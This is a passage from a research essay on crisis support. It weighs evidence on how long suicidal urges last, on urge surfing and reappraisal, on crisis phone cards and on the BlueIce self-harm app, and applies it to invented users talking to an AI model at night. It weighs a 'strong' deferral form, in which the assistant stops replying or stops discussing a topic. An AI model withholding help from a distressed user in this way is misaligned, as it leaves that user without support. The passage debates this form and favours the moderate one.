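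Ben's case suits deferral much better. His colleagues are probably asleep, so most of them would see an email sent tonight at about the same time as one sent at nine in the morning. In the moderate form of deferral, the assistant would listen, ask which parts of the fraud accusation he can prove, and offer to return to the draft after breakfast. In the strong form, it would also stop discussing the manager until then, a step that only the escalation argument supports.

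### When the person is in danger

The main objection is that an assistant may pause when someone is about to hurt or kill themselves. Supporters of the moderate form reply that any wait or limit would end as soon as someone may be at risk, and the assistant would turn to keeping them safe and getting them help. This exemption is sensible, but it works only if the assistant recognises the danger.

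One of Barkhuff's posters shows how hard that can be. This person hated AI but turned to it during an OCD spiral, feeling that without reassurance they might hurt themselves. The message could express an obsession, a real risk of self-harm or both. Zaboski and colleagues tell clinicians to distinguish unwanted intrusive thoughts of harm from suicidal thoughts and rate them separately. An assistant that treats an intrusive thought as an emergency may confirm the fear that the thought is dangerous, but if it mistakes suicidal intent for an intrusive thought, it may delay help that someone needs immediately.

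A clinician can clarify this in an interview, but an assistant may have only a few typed lines. According to Letters to Strangers, Dohnány and colleagues found that chatbots' content filters catch some openly suicidal statements but largely miss early warning signs in how a conversation develops. Ana's messages leave out her intentions and history.

The OCD research is of little use here. Halldorsson and Salkovskis, for example, interviewed 20 patients but excluded people at risk of suicide. The exemption could also backfire, by the same logic as the learning argument. If mentioning self-harm keeps the assistant talking, some users may learn to mention it, and others who have no such thoughts may find that only their kind of distress gets cut short.

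A missed warning sign does less damage in the moderate form. If the assistant misjudges how serious Ana's distress is at two o'clock, it is still talking to her fifteen minutes later and can ask again. In the strong form, the assistant may have already stopped replying by the time she reveals how serious things are.

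## How long an acute crisis lasts

Telling someone in acute distress to wait makes sense only if the worst of it passes before they act. That depends on how soon people act on an urge and how long the urge would last if they did nothing. Researchers have mostly studied how soon people act by interviewing survivors of suicide attempts. To find out how long the urge lasts, they have begun questioning people through their phones as suicidal thoughts come and go. Nearly all of this work concerns suicidal thinking, so applying it to panic, craving or Ben's rage is a guess.

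### How soon people act

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. For 47.6% of them, ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. The share rises to 74.4% when the time is measured from the decision to make the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

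Other researchers have also found both short and long intervals between deciding on suicide and attempting it. Simon and colleagues (2001) asked people who had nearly died how long they took. According to *When?*, a page from Means Matter, a Harvard suicide prevention project, 24% said less than five minutes, another 47% said an hour or less, and the remaining 29% took longer. Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), in *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, measured the same interval in 57 people and found two separate peaks, so an average would describe few of them. About 40% had acted within five minutes of deciding, and the other peak was at more than three hours, according to ScienceAlert.

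The intervals are longer in studies that measure from the onset of suicidal thoughts. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes in India, with nearly a quarter of people taking more than two hours. In *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015) found that of 2,274 people who came to emergency departments in Japan after an attempt, 59.7% had first had suicidal thoughts that same day, 21.6% two to seven days before, and 18.6% earlier.

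Deisenhammer and colleagues found that patients who took longer to act had a stronger intent to die than those who acted within minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, history of attempts or scores on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire. An assistant therefore couldn't safely conclude that a usually cautious user has plenty of time.

Almost all the Innsbruck patients said they could have contacted someone between the first thought and the attempt, and 63 of the 82 did have some contact, mostly by telephone with a partner, relative or friend. Only 16 told the other person that they wanted to die. Many people are therefore in touch with somebody during this very short interval without mentioning what is happening. Ana's first message to the assistant could be a contact of this kind, which adds to the case for asking her directly about suicide. The figures can't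 show how often such contact prevents an attempt, because anyone whose call led to help in time would not have been in the study.

### What survivors cannot report

The interviews measure the time until an attempt, and they include only crises that ended in one. They leave out people who had the same urge, waited and felt it fade. They also can't show how long the urge would have lasted in someone who acted after ten minutes. So the finding that half of attempters acted within ten minutes does not mean that half of suicidal crises last ten minutes, although people often repeat it as if it did.

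Interviews with survivors also leave out people who died. If people who consider suicide for longer have a stronger intent to die, as in Innsbruck, and stronger intent makes death more likely, these interviews will overstate how common quick attempts are. Records of deaths offer a partial check. Means Matter cites a study in which a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a break-up, within the previous 24 hours. This supports the idea that the final stage can be short, although the 24 hours are counted from the crisis rather than from the decision to attempt suicide.

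People can also misremember how long a crisis lasted. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may play down or exaggerate what they did, knowingly or not. Cáceda and colleagues found that time seemed to pass more slowly for people with more severe suicidal thoughts, so someone may honestly report ten minutes when only six have passed.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an impulsive attempt. In *Impulsive suicide attempts*, Rimkeviciene, O'Gorman and De Leo reviewed the definitions in use and found that the risk factors differed vastly depending on the definition. Asking people whether they had a plan doesn't reliably show whether an attempt was impulsive. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 29% of the people who had thought about suicide but denied ever making a plan reported having taken a preparatory step.

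That result helps explain how someone can make the final decision in a few minutes after months or years of suicidal thinking. *The forever decision* (2024), based on interviews with survivors, found that the process often spans years and that some people had made preparations years before the attempt. Someone may have considered suicide on and off since adolescence and planned much of it long ago, but made the final decision within minutes of a quarrel. An interviewer counting from the first suicidal thought in the current crisis might record ten minutes, while one taking a life history might record fifteen years. Both answers are correct, and they call for different kinds of help.

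### Following the urge as it happens

The best evidence on how long suicidal states last comes from momentary assessment, in which people repeatedly answer short questions on a phone about their thoughts and feelings. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with suicidal thoughts in the previous week. They collected 20,255 observations over 42 days and found that elevated states of suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.

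Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to. The app sent a survey five times a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On some days, it followed a survey with more questions every ten minutes for an hour. Spells of severe desire, meaning a rating of 8 or more, lasted 9.5 hours on average when calculated from the widely spaced answers alone, but 1.4 hours when calculated from the closely spaced ones.

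Infrequent surveys can make separate spells of distress look like one long one. Suppose a woman feels a severe desire to die at noon, is much calmer by 12:40, and feels the desire again at four. Surveys at noon and four would record only the two severe answers, which look like a single spell of at least four hours. Surveys every ten minutes would also record the calm period. Coppersmith and colleagues used statistical models that allow for uneven gaps between surveys, but no model can fully recover unrecorded changes.

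The 1.4-hour estimate is not definitive, however. Each burst lasted only an hour, too short to capture a whole long spell, and when the researchers combined all their data, the average for severe desire was about three hours. The estimate also depends on the cut-offs, which Coppersmith and colleagues describe as arbitrary. A person who moves from 8 to 7 has left the severe state by this definition but may still be very distressed.

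High suicidal intent fades faster than high suicidal desire. How strongly someone intends to act now predicts their intent for only two or three hours, while desire predicts later desire for about 20 hours. A rise in desire tends to come before a rise in intent, and the link is strongest two to three hours later. Someone who says "I want to die, but I'm not going to do anything" may be telling the truth and still be at greater risk a few hours later.

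Harvard Gazette's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* reports a similar result from an earlier study by the same laboratory. Most volunteers in that study, which used handheld computers, said at the end of the day that their suicidal thoughts had passed within an hour. Evidently, even people with a long history of suicidal thoughts can have them in short spells. In the newer study, the most common answer to both questions was zero, even though half the participants had experienced suicidal thoughts on at least 1,825 days of their lives, the equivalent of five years.

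A large gap in these figures is that Coppersmith and colleagues did not record suicidal behaviour, and they say that nobody yet knows how such rapid changes relate to it. Presumably most of these spells passed without any suicidal behaviour. A spell that ends in an attempt might be more intense or longer, or might differ only in what means were within reach.

### The hours after midnight

The phone surveys are also least informative about the time when Ana is typing. The app sent them only during each participant's waking hours, and some estimates left out episodes that began before bed and ended by morning.

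Most suicides happen during the day, when most people are awake. *The Mind After Midnight* describes research by Perlis and colleagues which found that, after adjusting for the share of the population awake at each hour, the risk is about three times higher between midnight and 6 a.m. than at other times. In *Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans*, 32 people in residential treatment reported their strongest suicidal urges between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. more often than chance would predict. The 18 people whom Littlewood, Gooding and colleagues (2016) interviewed for *Understanding the role of sleep in suicide risk* described being awake at night as a time of greater danger.

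Severe distress keeps people awake, so those still up at three in the morning were probably worse off to begin with, and the night itself may not be the cause of the higher risk. Either way, a user who mentions suicide to an assistant at that hour belongs to a higher-risk group, at a time when few friends are awake.

It is less clear whether using a phone makes such nights better or worse. In *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk*, Jacobucci, Jones and colleagues (2025) followed 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour for 28 days, taking screenshots every five seconds while they used their phones. Using the phone more than usual between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. was associated with stronger suicidal thoughts the next day. Typing between 1 and 5 a.m. was associated with weaker passive suicidal thoughts, such as the feeling that life is not worth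 living.

Typing at that hour may mean contact with someone, and that contact may help. But people who can write to a friend at 3 a.m. may already be doing better than those who can only scroll. Jacobucci and colleagues recorded whether a keyboard was on the screen, not what people typed or to whom, so the result can't be attributed to conversations with an assistant. It does count against treating all phone use at night as harmful.

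### Does delaying the act save lives?

The strongest evidence comes from measures that make a means of suicide harder to reach. If people waited and then acted anyway, or went elsewhere, these measures would achieve little.

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled before-and-after studies of places where suicides had been frequent. After authorities restricted access, deaths at those places fell by 91%, while deaths at similar places nearby stayed about the same. Suicides overall fell by an estimated 3%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. In one Australian study, such places accounted for only about 1% of suicides, so even preventing every death there would barely change the total.

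*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systematic reviews of 179 studies. Several kinds of restriction reduced deaths, some by a lot. The evidence was mixed on whether people switch to another place or means, and Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. The restrictions probably save lives, but most have no set length, so they can't show how long a delay has to be.

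Waiting periods for buying a gun come closer to testing delay itself, because the buyer can still have the gun, only some days later. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that they reduce gun suicides as moderate. More recent estimates agree on the direction and disagree about the size:

- Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used death records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12% fall in gun suicides, with a larger effect for each extra day of waiting.
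- Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a fall of about 5% in gun suicides and 2% in all suicides, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.
- Donohue, Cai and Ravi found a 6.1% fall among people aged 21 to 34 and no clear effect in older groups, as NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* (2024) reports.

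Hadah and colleagues found a 40% fall among people over 55, which is hard to reconcile with Donohue and his co-authors finding no clear effect in that group. The 2026 results also show that when states repealed their waiting periods, suicides that did not involve guns rose by 12.6%, far more than gun suicides did. A waiting period for guns has no obvious way of preventing those deaths, so something else was probably changing in the same states. The smaller estimates of around 5% seem more reliable.

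Even 5% is a substantial effect for a law that doesn't treat anyone's distress. But the waits last days, and they matter most to people who don't already have a gun. The border effect also matters for designing a pause, because it shows that a delay does less when there is a quick way around it. None of these laws made anyone wait for help, so they are evidence only for delaying the act.

### Ten minutes, an hour, the next morning

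The averages from the phone surveys come from a model that assumes a severe spell is equally likely to end in any given minute. On that assumption, we can roughly estimate how many spells end early. If they last 1.4 hours on average, about 11% end within ten minutes and 51% within an hour. If they average three hours, as in the combined data, about 5% end within ten minutes and 29% within an hour.

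Ana's urge to hurt herself will most likely still be there when a ten-minute pause ends, assuming that such an urge behaves like a desire to die. The pause may still be worthwhile. In Innsbruck, three quarters of patients went from decision to attempt within ten minutes, and any interruption between the two gives them time to reconsider or someone else time to reach them. *When to quit*, a study of persistence and attempted suicide, points out that waiting can feel harder and harder while the distress continues. If time also seems to pass slowly, ten minutes alone may be very hard to bear. A pause this short makes sense as a way to delay the act, with somebody or something keeping her company and another ten minutes to follow.

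A one-hour plan fits the evidence better, provided nobody assumes the crisis will be over by then, because between about half and 70% of severe spells would still be going. A sensible plan for Ana would cover the time until about five in the morning, put distance between her and anything she might use to hurt herself, and include asking her again how strong the urge is.

A next-day appointment is too late to help at the peak. By nine in the morning, seven hours after Ana's first message, more than 90% of severe spells would have ended at least once, even at the longer average, although some would have come back. Ben would find his email waiting after a similar gap, but these studies did not measure anger, so there is no comparable figure for how he will feel.

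The appointment matters because the desire to die can persist through the following day after intent has dropped, and the longer process can go on for years. *The forever decision* also found that survivors had rarely been able to talk openly with the people around them about wanting to die. If Ana wakes up feeling better, she may well think she no longer needs to see anyone. That is a good time for the assistant, or the friend she didn't want to wake, to encourage her to go anyway.

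## What lowers an urge or strong emotion in the moment

A severe spell of distress usually lasts longer than a ten-minute pause, so anyone who asks Ana to wait also has to give her something to do. Therapists teach many techniques for getting through such a spell without making things worse, an ability they call distress tolerance. Some are meant to weaken the feeling by having the person turn their attention elsewhere or find another way to see the situation. Others, such as urge surfing, help the person avoid acting on the feeling without trying to weaken it.

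### How urge surfing works

The psychologist Alan Marlatt developed urge surfing as part of relapse prevention, a treatment that prepares people who have given up alcohol or drugs for situations in which they might start again. *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) describes the technique: the client pictures a craving as a wave and rides it until it breaks, without fighting it or giving in. Clients also learn to see the craving as a conditioned response, like Pavlov's dog salivating at the sound of a bell, and not as proof that they want a drink.

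*Urge Surfing* (Walsh, 2006), a training handout for clinicians, describes how to guide someone through it:

1. Find where the urge shows up in the body, perhaps as a tight chest or restless hands.
2. Describe the sensation closely. It may be tight or loose, hot or cold, with sharp or fuzzy edges.
3. Watch it for at least five breaths and notice whether it grows, shrinks or changes. When thoughts intrude, go back to the sensation.
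4. Talk for a few minutes about whatever set off the urge, then return to the body and see what is different.

Rating the urge from 0 to 10 at the start and end makes any change easier to see. The person waits until afterwards to decide whether to act, and by then may no longer want to.

*Mindfulness-Based Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders* (Witkiewitz, Marlatt and Walker, 2005) quotes Marlatt's view that not acting on an urge weakens the habit, so urge surfing should also make later urges easier to resist. The reasoning is much the same as for reassurance in OCD.

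Walsh claims that drug urges almost never last longer than about 30 minutes when the person has no opportunity to use. The handout cites no study for this, and spells of severe suicidal desire last longer on average. Walsh also says that people in detoxification centres, where they can't get their drug, are often surprised by how little they crave it. If urges to self-harm work the same way, that is another reason for Ana to put anything she might use out of reach first.

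Walsh also says that people can learn urge surfing only by practising it, and that clients need three or four guided attempts before they trust it enough to use it alone. Someone who first hears of it at two in the morning will probably find it harder than the people in most descriptions of it do.

### What the smoking trials found

Much of the experimental evidence comes from smokers, because researchers can safely provoke a craving and then count how many cigarettes people smoke. In *Surfing the urge*, Bowen and Marlatt (2009) recruited 123 student smokers who wanted to change their smoking. The students went without cigarettes for about 17 hours on average and then faced cigarettes in the laboratory. An 11-minute recording guided one group through urge surfing, while the other group coped as they usually did.

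The students who had learned urge surfing reported similar urges to the other group during the session, a day later and a week later, but they smoked significantly fewer cigarettes over the following seven days. Bowen and Marlatt suggest that the technique may change how people respond to an urge without at first weakening it.

An earlier study, also titled *Surfing the urge*, is consistent with this idea. Ostafin and Marlatt (2008) found that, among 50 students, the link between automatic motivation to drink and hazardous drinking depended on how much they accepted their own experience. This finding was correlational, so we can't conclude from it that teaching acceptance would weaken the link.

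Rogojanski, Vettese and Antony (2011), in *Coping with Cigarette Cravings*, compared urge surfing with suppression, or trying to push the craving away. The 61 smokers were older than Bowen and Marlatt's students and smoked more, about 16 cigarettes a day compared with five. Both groups smoked less over the next week and did not differ in smoking or craving, but the urge surfing group reported less negative emotion at the end of the week.

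This was a weak test of what happens at the peak of a craving. The participants had smoked half an hour before the session, and seeing cigarettes did not raise their craving, though it was meant to. The study also had no group without a technique, so both groups might have smoked less simply because they had joined it.

*Mindfulness, Acceptance and Defusion Strategies in Smokers* (Serfaty, Gale and colleagues, 2017) reviewed these two trials and ten other laboratory studies of related techniques. Five of the 12 studies recorded how much people smoked afterwards. In three of those five, including Bowen and Marlatt's, people who had learned to observe or accept their cravings smoked less than a comparison group but craved cigarettes just as much. This is what one would expect if the techniques make people less likely to act on an urge.

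When Serfaty and colleagues combined the results, however, the techniques reduced craving by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, compared with doing something neutral such as reading. They reduced negative emotion somewhat more. Their combined effect on smoking was not statistically significant against any kind of comparison group, but each smoking estimate came from only two or three studies, which could easily have missed a modest benefit. None of the 12 studies kept the experimenters unaware of which technique each person was using.

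It is therefore plausible, but not established, that an urge can stay strong while having less effect on behaviour. Telling Ana about this possibility could still be useful. Otherwise, if she still wanted to hurt herself after ten minutes, she might conclude that the exercise had failed.

### From cigarettes to self-harm

These results may not apply to Ana. The students succeeded if they smoked fewer cigarettes, and one lapse did them little harm, but Ana needs to get through one particular night without acting on her urge at all. The students were also volunteers in a laboratory, some hoping to quit, whereas Ana has just lost her partner and didn't choose the timing.

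People may also self-harm for different reasons than they smoke. *Beating Adolescent Self-Harm (BASH)* (Greenhalgh, Tingley and colleagues, 2021) lists the most common reasons for self-harm as relieving tension, escaping unbearable emotional pain, punishing oneself and showing others how bad one feels. Smoking can also relieve tension, but a smoker who waits out a craving has dealt with most of the immediate problem. If Ana waits out her urge, the break-up still hurts, and she may need comfort or company as much as a technique for managing the urge.

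The results of relapse prevention vary even between addictive substances. Witkiewitz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which the correlation between receiving relapse prevention and better outcomes was 0.37 for alcohol but only 0.09 for smoking. These figures cover whole programmes rather than urge surfing alone, but they suggest that a technique could work better or worse for self-harm than for smoking. The smoking trials therefore justify offering urge surfing to Ana and watching how she responds, but not relying on it.

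### Distraction and reappraisal

Distraction means turning attention to something else. Reappraisal means finding another way to understand what happened. Ana could distract herself with music, or reappraise the break-up by reminding herself that the end of one relationship doesn't mean nobody will ever love her.

In a handout, Walsh advises against distraction and arguing with an urge, saying they usually feed it. Walsh cites the "white bear" experiments, in which people told not to think about white bears later thought about them more. But trying not to think about something is different from becoming absorbed in something else. Serfaty and colleagues also found no significant difference in craving between smokers who suppressed their cravings and those who observed or accepted them, so Walsh's warning looks too strong.

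In the smoking studies, reappraisal did somewhat better than acceptance at weakening the urge itself. In one trial from the review by Serfaty and colleagues, 94 smokers received brief written instructions to reappraise, accept or suppress. Those who reappraised reported less craving and less negative emotion than those who accepted, and craving rose in the acceptance and suppression groups. In another trial, reappraisal reduced craving relative to suppression both immediately and a day later, while a technique for stepping back from one's thoughts did not.

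However, reappraisal takes mental effort, which may be difficult for someone in acute distress. Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, cite research showing that people choose reappraisal less often than distraction or suppression. Their stress app therefore offered breathing, mindfulness and muscle relaxation at stressful moments and saved most of the exercises that involved more thinking for the evening.

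*Quality of engagement with in-the-moment digital CBT during periods of distress* (Ball, Flics and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether suicidal people can manage such exercises. The researchers followed 23 adults for 28 days after a hospital stay for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In hospital, a therapist had taught each of them three exercises. In the first, they observed their thoughts and feelings without judging them. In the second, they named an emotion, the urge it caused, and a better alternative with its likely consequences. In the third, called reappraisal, they wrote down a distressing thought and looked for other interpretations. Three times a day, they received an invitation on their phones to choose one of the exercises.

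Raters scored 945 completed exercises from 0 to 2 for how complete and relevant the written answers were. The average was 1.67, and 60% received full marks. Patients' answers scored lower when their suicidal urge or intent was high. Reappraisal had the lowest average score, 1.58, compared with 1.71 for observing and 1.74 for finding an alternative action.

By contrast, anger, agitation and hopelessness did not significantly predict worse answers. People may be able to think clearly about alternatives while furious, at least after some training, but 23 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect. A poor answer also doesn't prove that a patient did the exercise badly, since they might think it through but type only three words.

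When Ball and colleagues combined all three exercises, how well patients did them was not linked to feeling better afterwards. For individual exercises, patients who did better at finding an alternative action had larger falls in suicidal intent and anger, and those who did better at reappraisal had larger falls in anger. But the study tested three exercises against 11 ratings, so one or two links could have appeared by chance. It also didn't compare doing an exercise with doing nothing.

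These findings favour something simple for the most intense part of a crisis, and physical effort is another candidate. Luo, Gan and colleagues reviewed 67 trials in *Cue-reactivity targeted smoking cessation intervention in individuals with tobacco use disorder* (2023) and found that exercise and brain stimulation looked more likely to reduce craving than other treatments, though they did not assess the quality of the trials. Serfaty and colleagues describe an experiment in which smokers who tensed their muscles for five minutes ended up less irritable, tense and restless than smokers who moved their attention slowly through the body. Another experiment, with ten-minute sessions, found no such difference. One advantage of tensing a muscle is that someone who can barely think can still do it.

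### Does talking calm people down?

Talking can mean describing a feeling, planning the next hour or repeatedly going over an insult, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect. Retelling an insult also rehearses it, so psychologists have long doubted the common belief that venting, such as ranting to a friend, reduces anger.

Clients usually want to tell the story behind an urge straight away. In Walsh's way of teaching urge surfing, the therapist promises to come back to the story but first asks about the sensation in the body. They then spend a few minutes on the story and check the sensation again. This keeps the story from taking over and shows the client whether talking about it made the urge stronger or weaker.

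An assistant could do something similar with Ben. It might acknowledge that his manager's behaviour sounds unfair, ask him to rate his anger from 0 to 10, and let him tell the story once. If his rating is higher afterwards, retelling the story is unlikely to calm him. The assistant could then try the exercise Ball's patients used to look for an alternative action. Ben would name his anger and the urge to send the accusation tonight, and then something else he could do, such as writing down the dates and documents an employment lawyer would ask for. He would also compare how each choice would feel tonight and look in a month.

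This would give Ben something useful to do with his anger without requiring him to forgive anyone. He may also be right about the fraud, and the notes would help him if he is. But Ball's patients had learned the exercise from a therapist beforehand, and Ben would be trying it for the first time while furious.

### A self-harm app in a randomised trial

BlueIce is a British app for adolescents who self-harm and are already receiving mental health care. It asks users to rate their mood. If the rating is low, it offers a menu that includes music, photographs of happy memories, breathing exercises, a diary for challenging negative thoughts, a "ride it out" section and the phone numbers of friends. Users then rate their mood again, and the app leads those who still feel they may hurt themselves through a few questions to emergency contacts.

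In an early study without a comparison group, 19 of 26 users of the self-harm prevention app BlueIce reported that they had reduced or stopped self-harm after 12 weeks. Stallard, Whittle and colleagues (2024) then randomly assigned 170 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to receive their usual care with or without the app (*Clinical effectiveness and safety of adding a self-harm prevention app (BlueIce)*).

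After 12 weeks, scores on a self-harm questionnaire had fallen by 7.1 points in the group with the app and by 5.5 points in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and by six months it had almost disappeared. Because the adolescents without the app improved nearly as much, the earlier figure of 19 in 26 is weak evidence of the app's own effect.

The trial doesn't rule out an effect of BlueIce. Stallard and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of two points, but the 12-week result was compatible with anything from 1.2 points in favour of usual care to 4.4 points in favour of the app. The app group also had six hospital admissions, compared with 17 in the usual-care group. The combined difference in admissions, emergency visits and reports of worsening self-harm came close to statistical significance. This is promising, but the admissions involved only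 16 adolescents, so a few individuals could have changed the result.

Users were more positive. *Acceptability, use and safety of the BlueIce self-harm prevention app* (Stallard, Whittle and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 60 of the 85 adolescents in the app group. Of the 47 who had used BlueIce while thinking about self-harm, 36 said it had prevented at least one episode. But 33 of the 47 had also used it and then hurt themselves.

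These answers can fit the main trial result in several ways. The app may have prevented some episodes, but too few to make a clear difference over 12 weeks. Some urges would have faded without it, and a user can't know which ones. Adolescents without the app may also have got through similar nights using what they had learned in therapy.

The interviews are perhaps most useful for showing why the app sometimes didn't help. Some users felt too overwhelmed to concentrate on it. Others had already decided to hurt themselves, felt sure it wouldn't help, or forgot that it existed. Six suggested adding reminders. Users turned to the list of distracting activities about twice as often as to the section on negative thoughts, which fits the evidence that reappraisal is hard in a crisis.

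An assistant might avoid some of these problems. Ana is already typing to it, so she doesn't have to remember to open it, and it can shorten an exercise when she says she can't concentrate. It would still have difficulty helping someone who has already decided to self-harm. The trial excluded adolescents at immediate risk of suicide, so its finding that no user blamed the app for an episode of self-harm does not apply to everyone who might write to an assistant.

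### Ten minutes with Ana

The following example and its ratings are invented. Ana has told the assistant that she doesn't want to die but wants to hurt herself. It has given her a crisis line number, and she has agreed to wait ten minutes before doing anything.

| Minute | What happens | Urge, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ana puts anything she might use out of reach and gives her first rating. | 8 |
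| 2 | She finds the urge in her body, as a hot, tight band across her chest with hard edges. | 8 |
| 4 | She watches the band for five breaths. She keeps thinking of her partner, and the urge gets stronger. | 9 |
| 6 | The assistant stops the body exercise. Ana clenches and relaxes her fists, then plays a song she knows and follows the words. | 8 |
| 8 | She briefly checks her chest again. The band is looser and lower down. | 7 |
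| 10 | The assistant asks again about suicide and whether she can keep herself safe for another ten minutes. She says she can. | 7 |

The change of plan after minute four departs from Walsh's instructions. Walsh counts any change as progress, even a stronger sensation, because it shows that an urge isn't fixed. That is reasonable for an itch during practice, but when the urge is to self-harm, an assistant should treat a rising number as a reason to try something else. Watching the body may also work badly for panic, since a racing heart is often part of what frightens the person. If Ana said at any point that she intended to kill herself or couldn't keep herself safe, the assistant should stop the exercise and urge her to get emergency help.

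Her drop from 8 to 7 wouldn't show that the exercise worked. People tend to ask for help when they feel especially bad, so their next rating is often lower whatever they do in between. Oba and colleagues' test of a stress app on eight Japanese adults has the same problem. Average stress fell from 48 to 42 out of 100 after an exercise, but the study didn't compare this with similar moments without an exercise.

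Researchers can deal with this by randomly varying what each person receives from one difficult moment to the next. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) describe such a trial with smokers in *App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults*. When participants enter a place where they often smoke, their phones show a message about distraction, one about accepting the urge, or a control message, and the researchers measure the urge within the next 15 minutes. A similar trial could compare a guided wait with ordinary supportive conversation, beginning with people at lower risk than Ana.

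At minute ten, Ana still has a strong urge, but she hasn't acted on it and has agreed to wait again. She could spend most of the next ten minutes listening to music and do one short task that takes little thought, such as texting her friend "Are you awake?"

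## Whether round-the-clock help from people reduces harm

If Ana's friend doesn't text back at 2 a.m., she can still reach someone on a crisis line. People who want an assistant to direct her there assume that calling would make her safer. Researchers have tested a similar idea by guaranteeing patients who had hurt themselves a professional to phone at any hour, then counting how many did so again. The results are mixed and seem to depend on who the patients are and who answers.

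### A card with a psychiatrist's number

The idea began with a "green card" for people who had come to hospital after harming themselves for the first time. It gave them quick, easy access to an on-call trainee psychiatrist. After a year, Morgan and Jones, in *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm*, found significantly less actual or seriously threatened self-harm among patients given the card than in a comparison group, and considerably less demand on medical services. The self-harm result is harder to interpret because it counts threats together with acts, and someone who can phone a doctor has less need to threaten self-harm to see one.

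*Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients* (Evans, Morgan and colleagues, 1999) reports a much larger trial that also included people who had harmed themselves before. All 827 patients received the usual care, and a randomly chosen half also got a card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for the next six months. The odds ratio for repeating self-harm in that time was 1.20, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means the patients with cards did worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 1.75, so the card could have lowered the odds by as much as 18% or raised them by as much as 75%.

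The result had barely changed after 12 months, when 21.6% of patients with a card had returned to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 18.8% of those without one (odds ratio 1.19, 0.85 to 1.67).

At six months, first-time patients seemed to benefit from the card and people with a history of self-harm seemed to do worse. The apparent benefit had mostly gone by 12 months, when 13.6% of first-time patients with a card had harmed themselves again, against 15% without one. Among people with a history, the figures were 30.9% with a card and 22.5% without. The data for this group were still just compatible with no difference, though a real gap of that size would be alarming. The contrast between first-time and repeat patients could easily be chance, and Evans and colleagues called their conclusions about these subgroups speculative.

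Only 70 of the 417 patients with a card phoned during the six months, most of them once. Their odds of harming themselves again were nearly five times those of patients who had a card and didn't call, presumably because people call when they are in most danger. With so few callers, even very helpful calls would have had only a modest effect on the whole group, so the trial is a good test of handing out cards but not of the calls themselves.

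### Can attention reward self-harm?

After the trial, a critic suggested that some people who repeatedly harm themselves do so to communicate, and that extra attention might make the habit worse. Evans (2000), in *Authors' reply*, accepted this as one possible explanation and also suggested that a short call with a psychiatrist in training might not be "containing enough", meaning that it could stir up strong feelings without helping the caller manage them.

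These two explanations call for different remedies. A service should be careful about how much attention follows an episode of self-harm if attention is the problem, but should improve its calls if they offered too little. The trial can't distinguish between the explanations, and Evans doubted that anyone would investigate further, given the ethical difficulties. Evans also raised the "safety net" hypothesis for first-time patients, that knowing they have the card may help them even if they never use it.

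For *Appropriate interventions for the prevention and management of self-harm*, Hume and Platt (2007) interviewed 14 people in an Edinburgh hospital who had harmed themselves repeatedly. Seven talked about having a psychiatric illness, and six of those described self-harm as a way to get support and attention when they were frustrated at getting none for their illness. One called it a "sure thing" for being admitted. Attention did reward self-harm for these patients, but mainly because help was so hard to get any other way. A phone line that people can call before they harm themselves ought to weaken that link.

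Eight of the 14 liked the idea of an emergency card. But four who had used one, or a similar emergency contact, reported bad experiences or felt uneasy about it. A 37-year-old man didn't want to be "a nuisance", which is close to Ana's reason for not waking her friend.

### First-time patients again

A later French trial, AlgoS, was designed to treat first-time and repeat patients differently. *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed its data on 1,040 people who had attempted suicide. In the group that received extra help, first-time patients got a card with a free number they could call at any hour. Those with an earlier attempt got a phone call from a psychologist 10 to 21 days later, followed in some cases by postcards.

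The main result was inconclusive. Within six months, 12.8% of the group with extra help had made another attempt, compared with 17.2% of the group without it, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among first-time patients, however, 6.2% of those with the card had made another attempt after six months, compared with 13.3% of those without it. After 13 to 14 months, the figures were 9.8% and 19.5%. The calls and postcards made no clear difference for the other patients.

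Because AlgoS assigned patients at random, comparing first-time patients across its groups is reasonably fair. But Messiah and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing an inconclusive main result, and analyses chosen that way tend to produce favourable findings. Together, the AlgoS result and the original green card study make a benefit for first-time patients plausible. The Bristol figures at 12 months are the main reason to doubt it.

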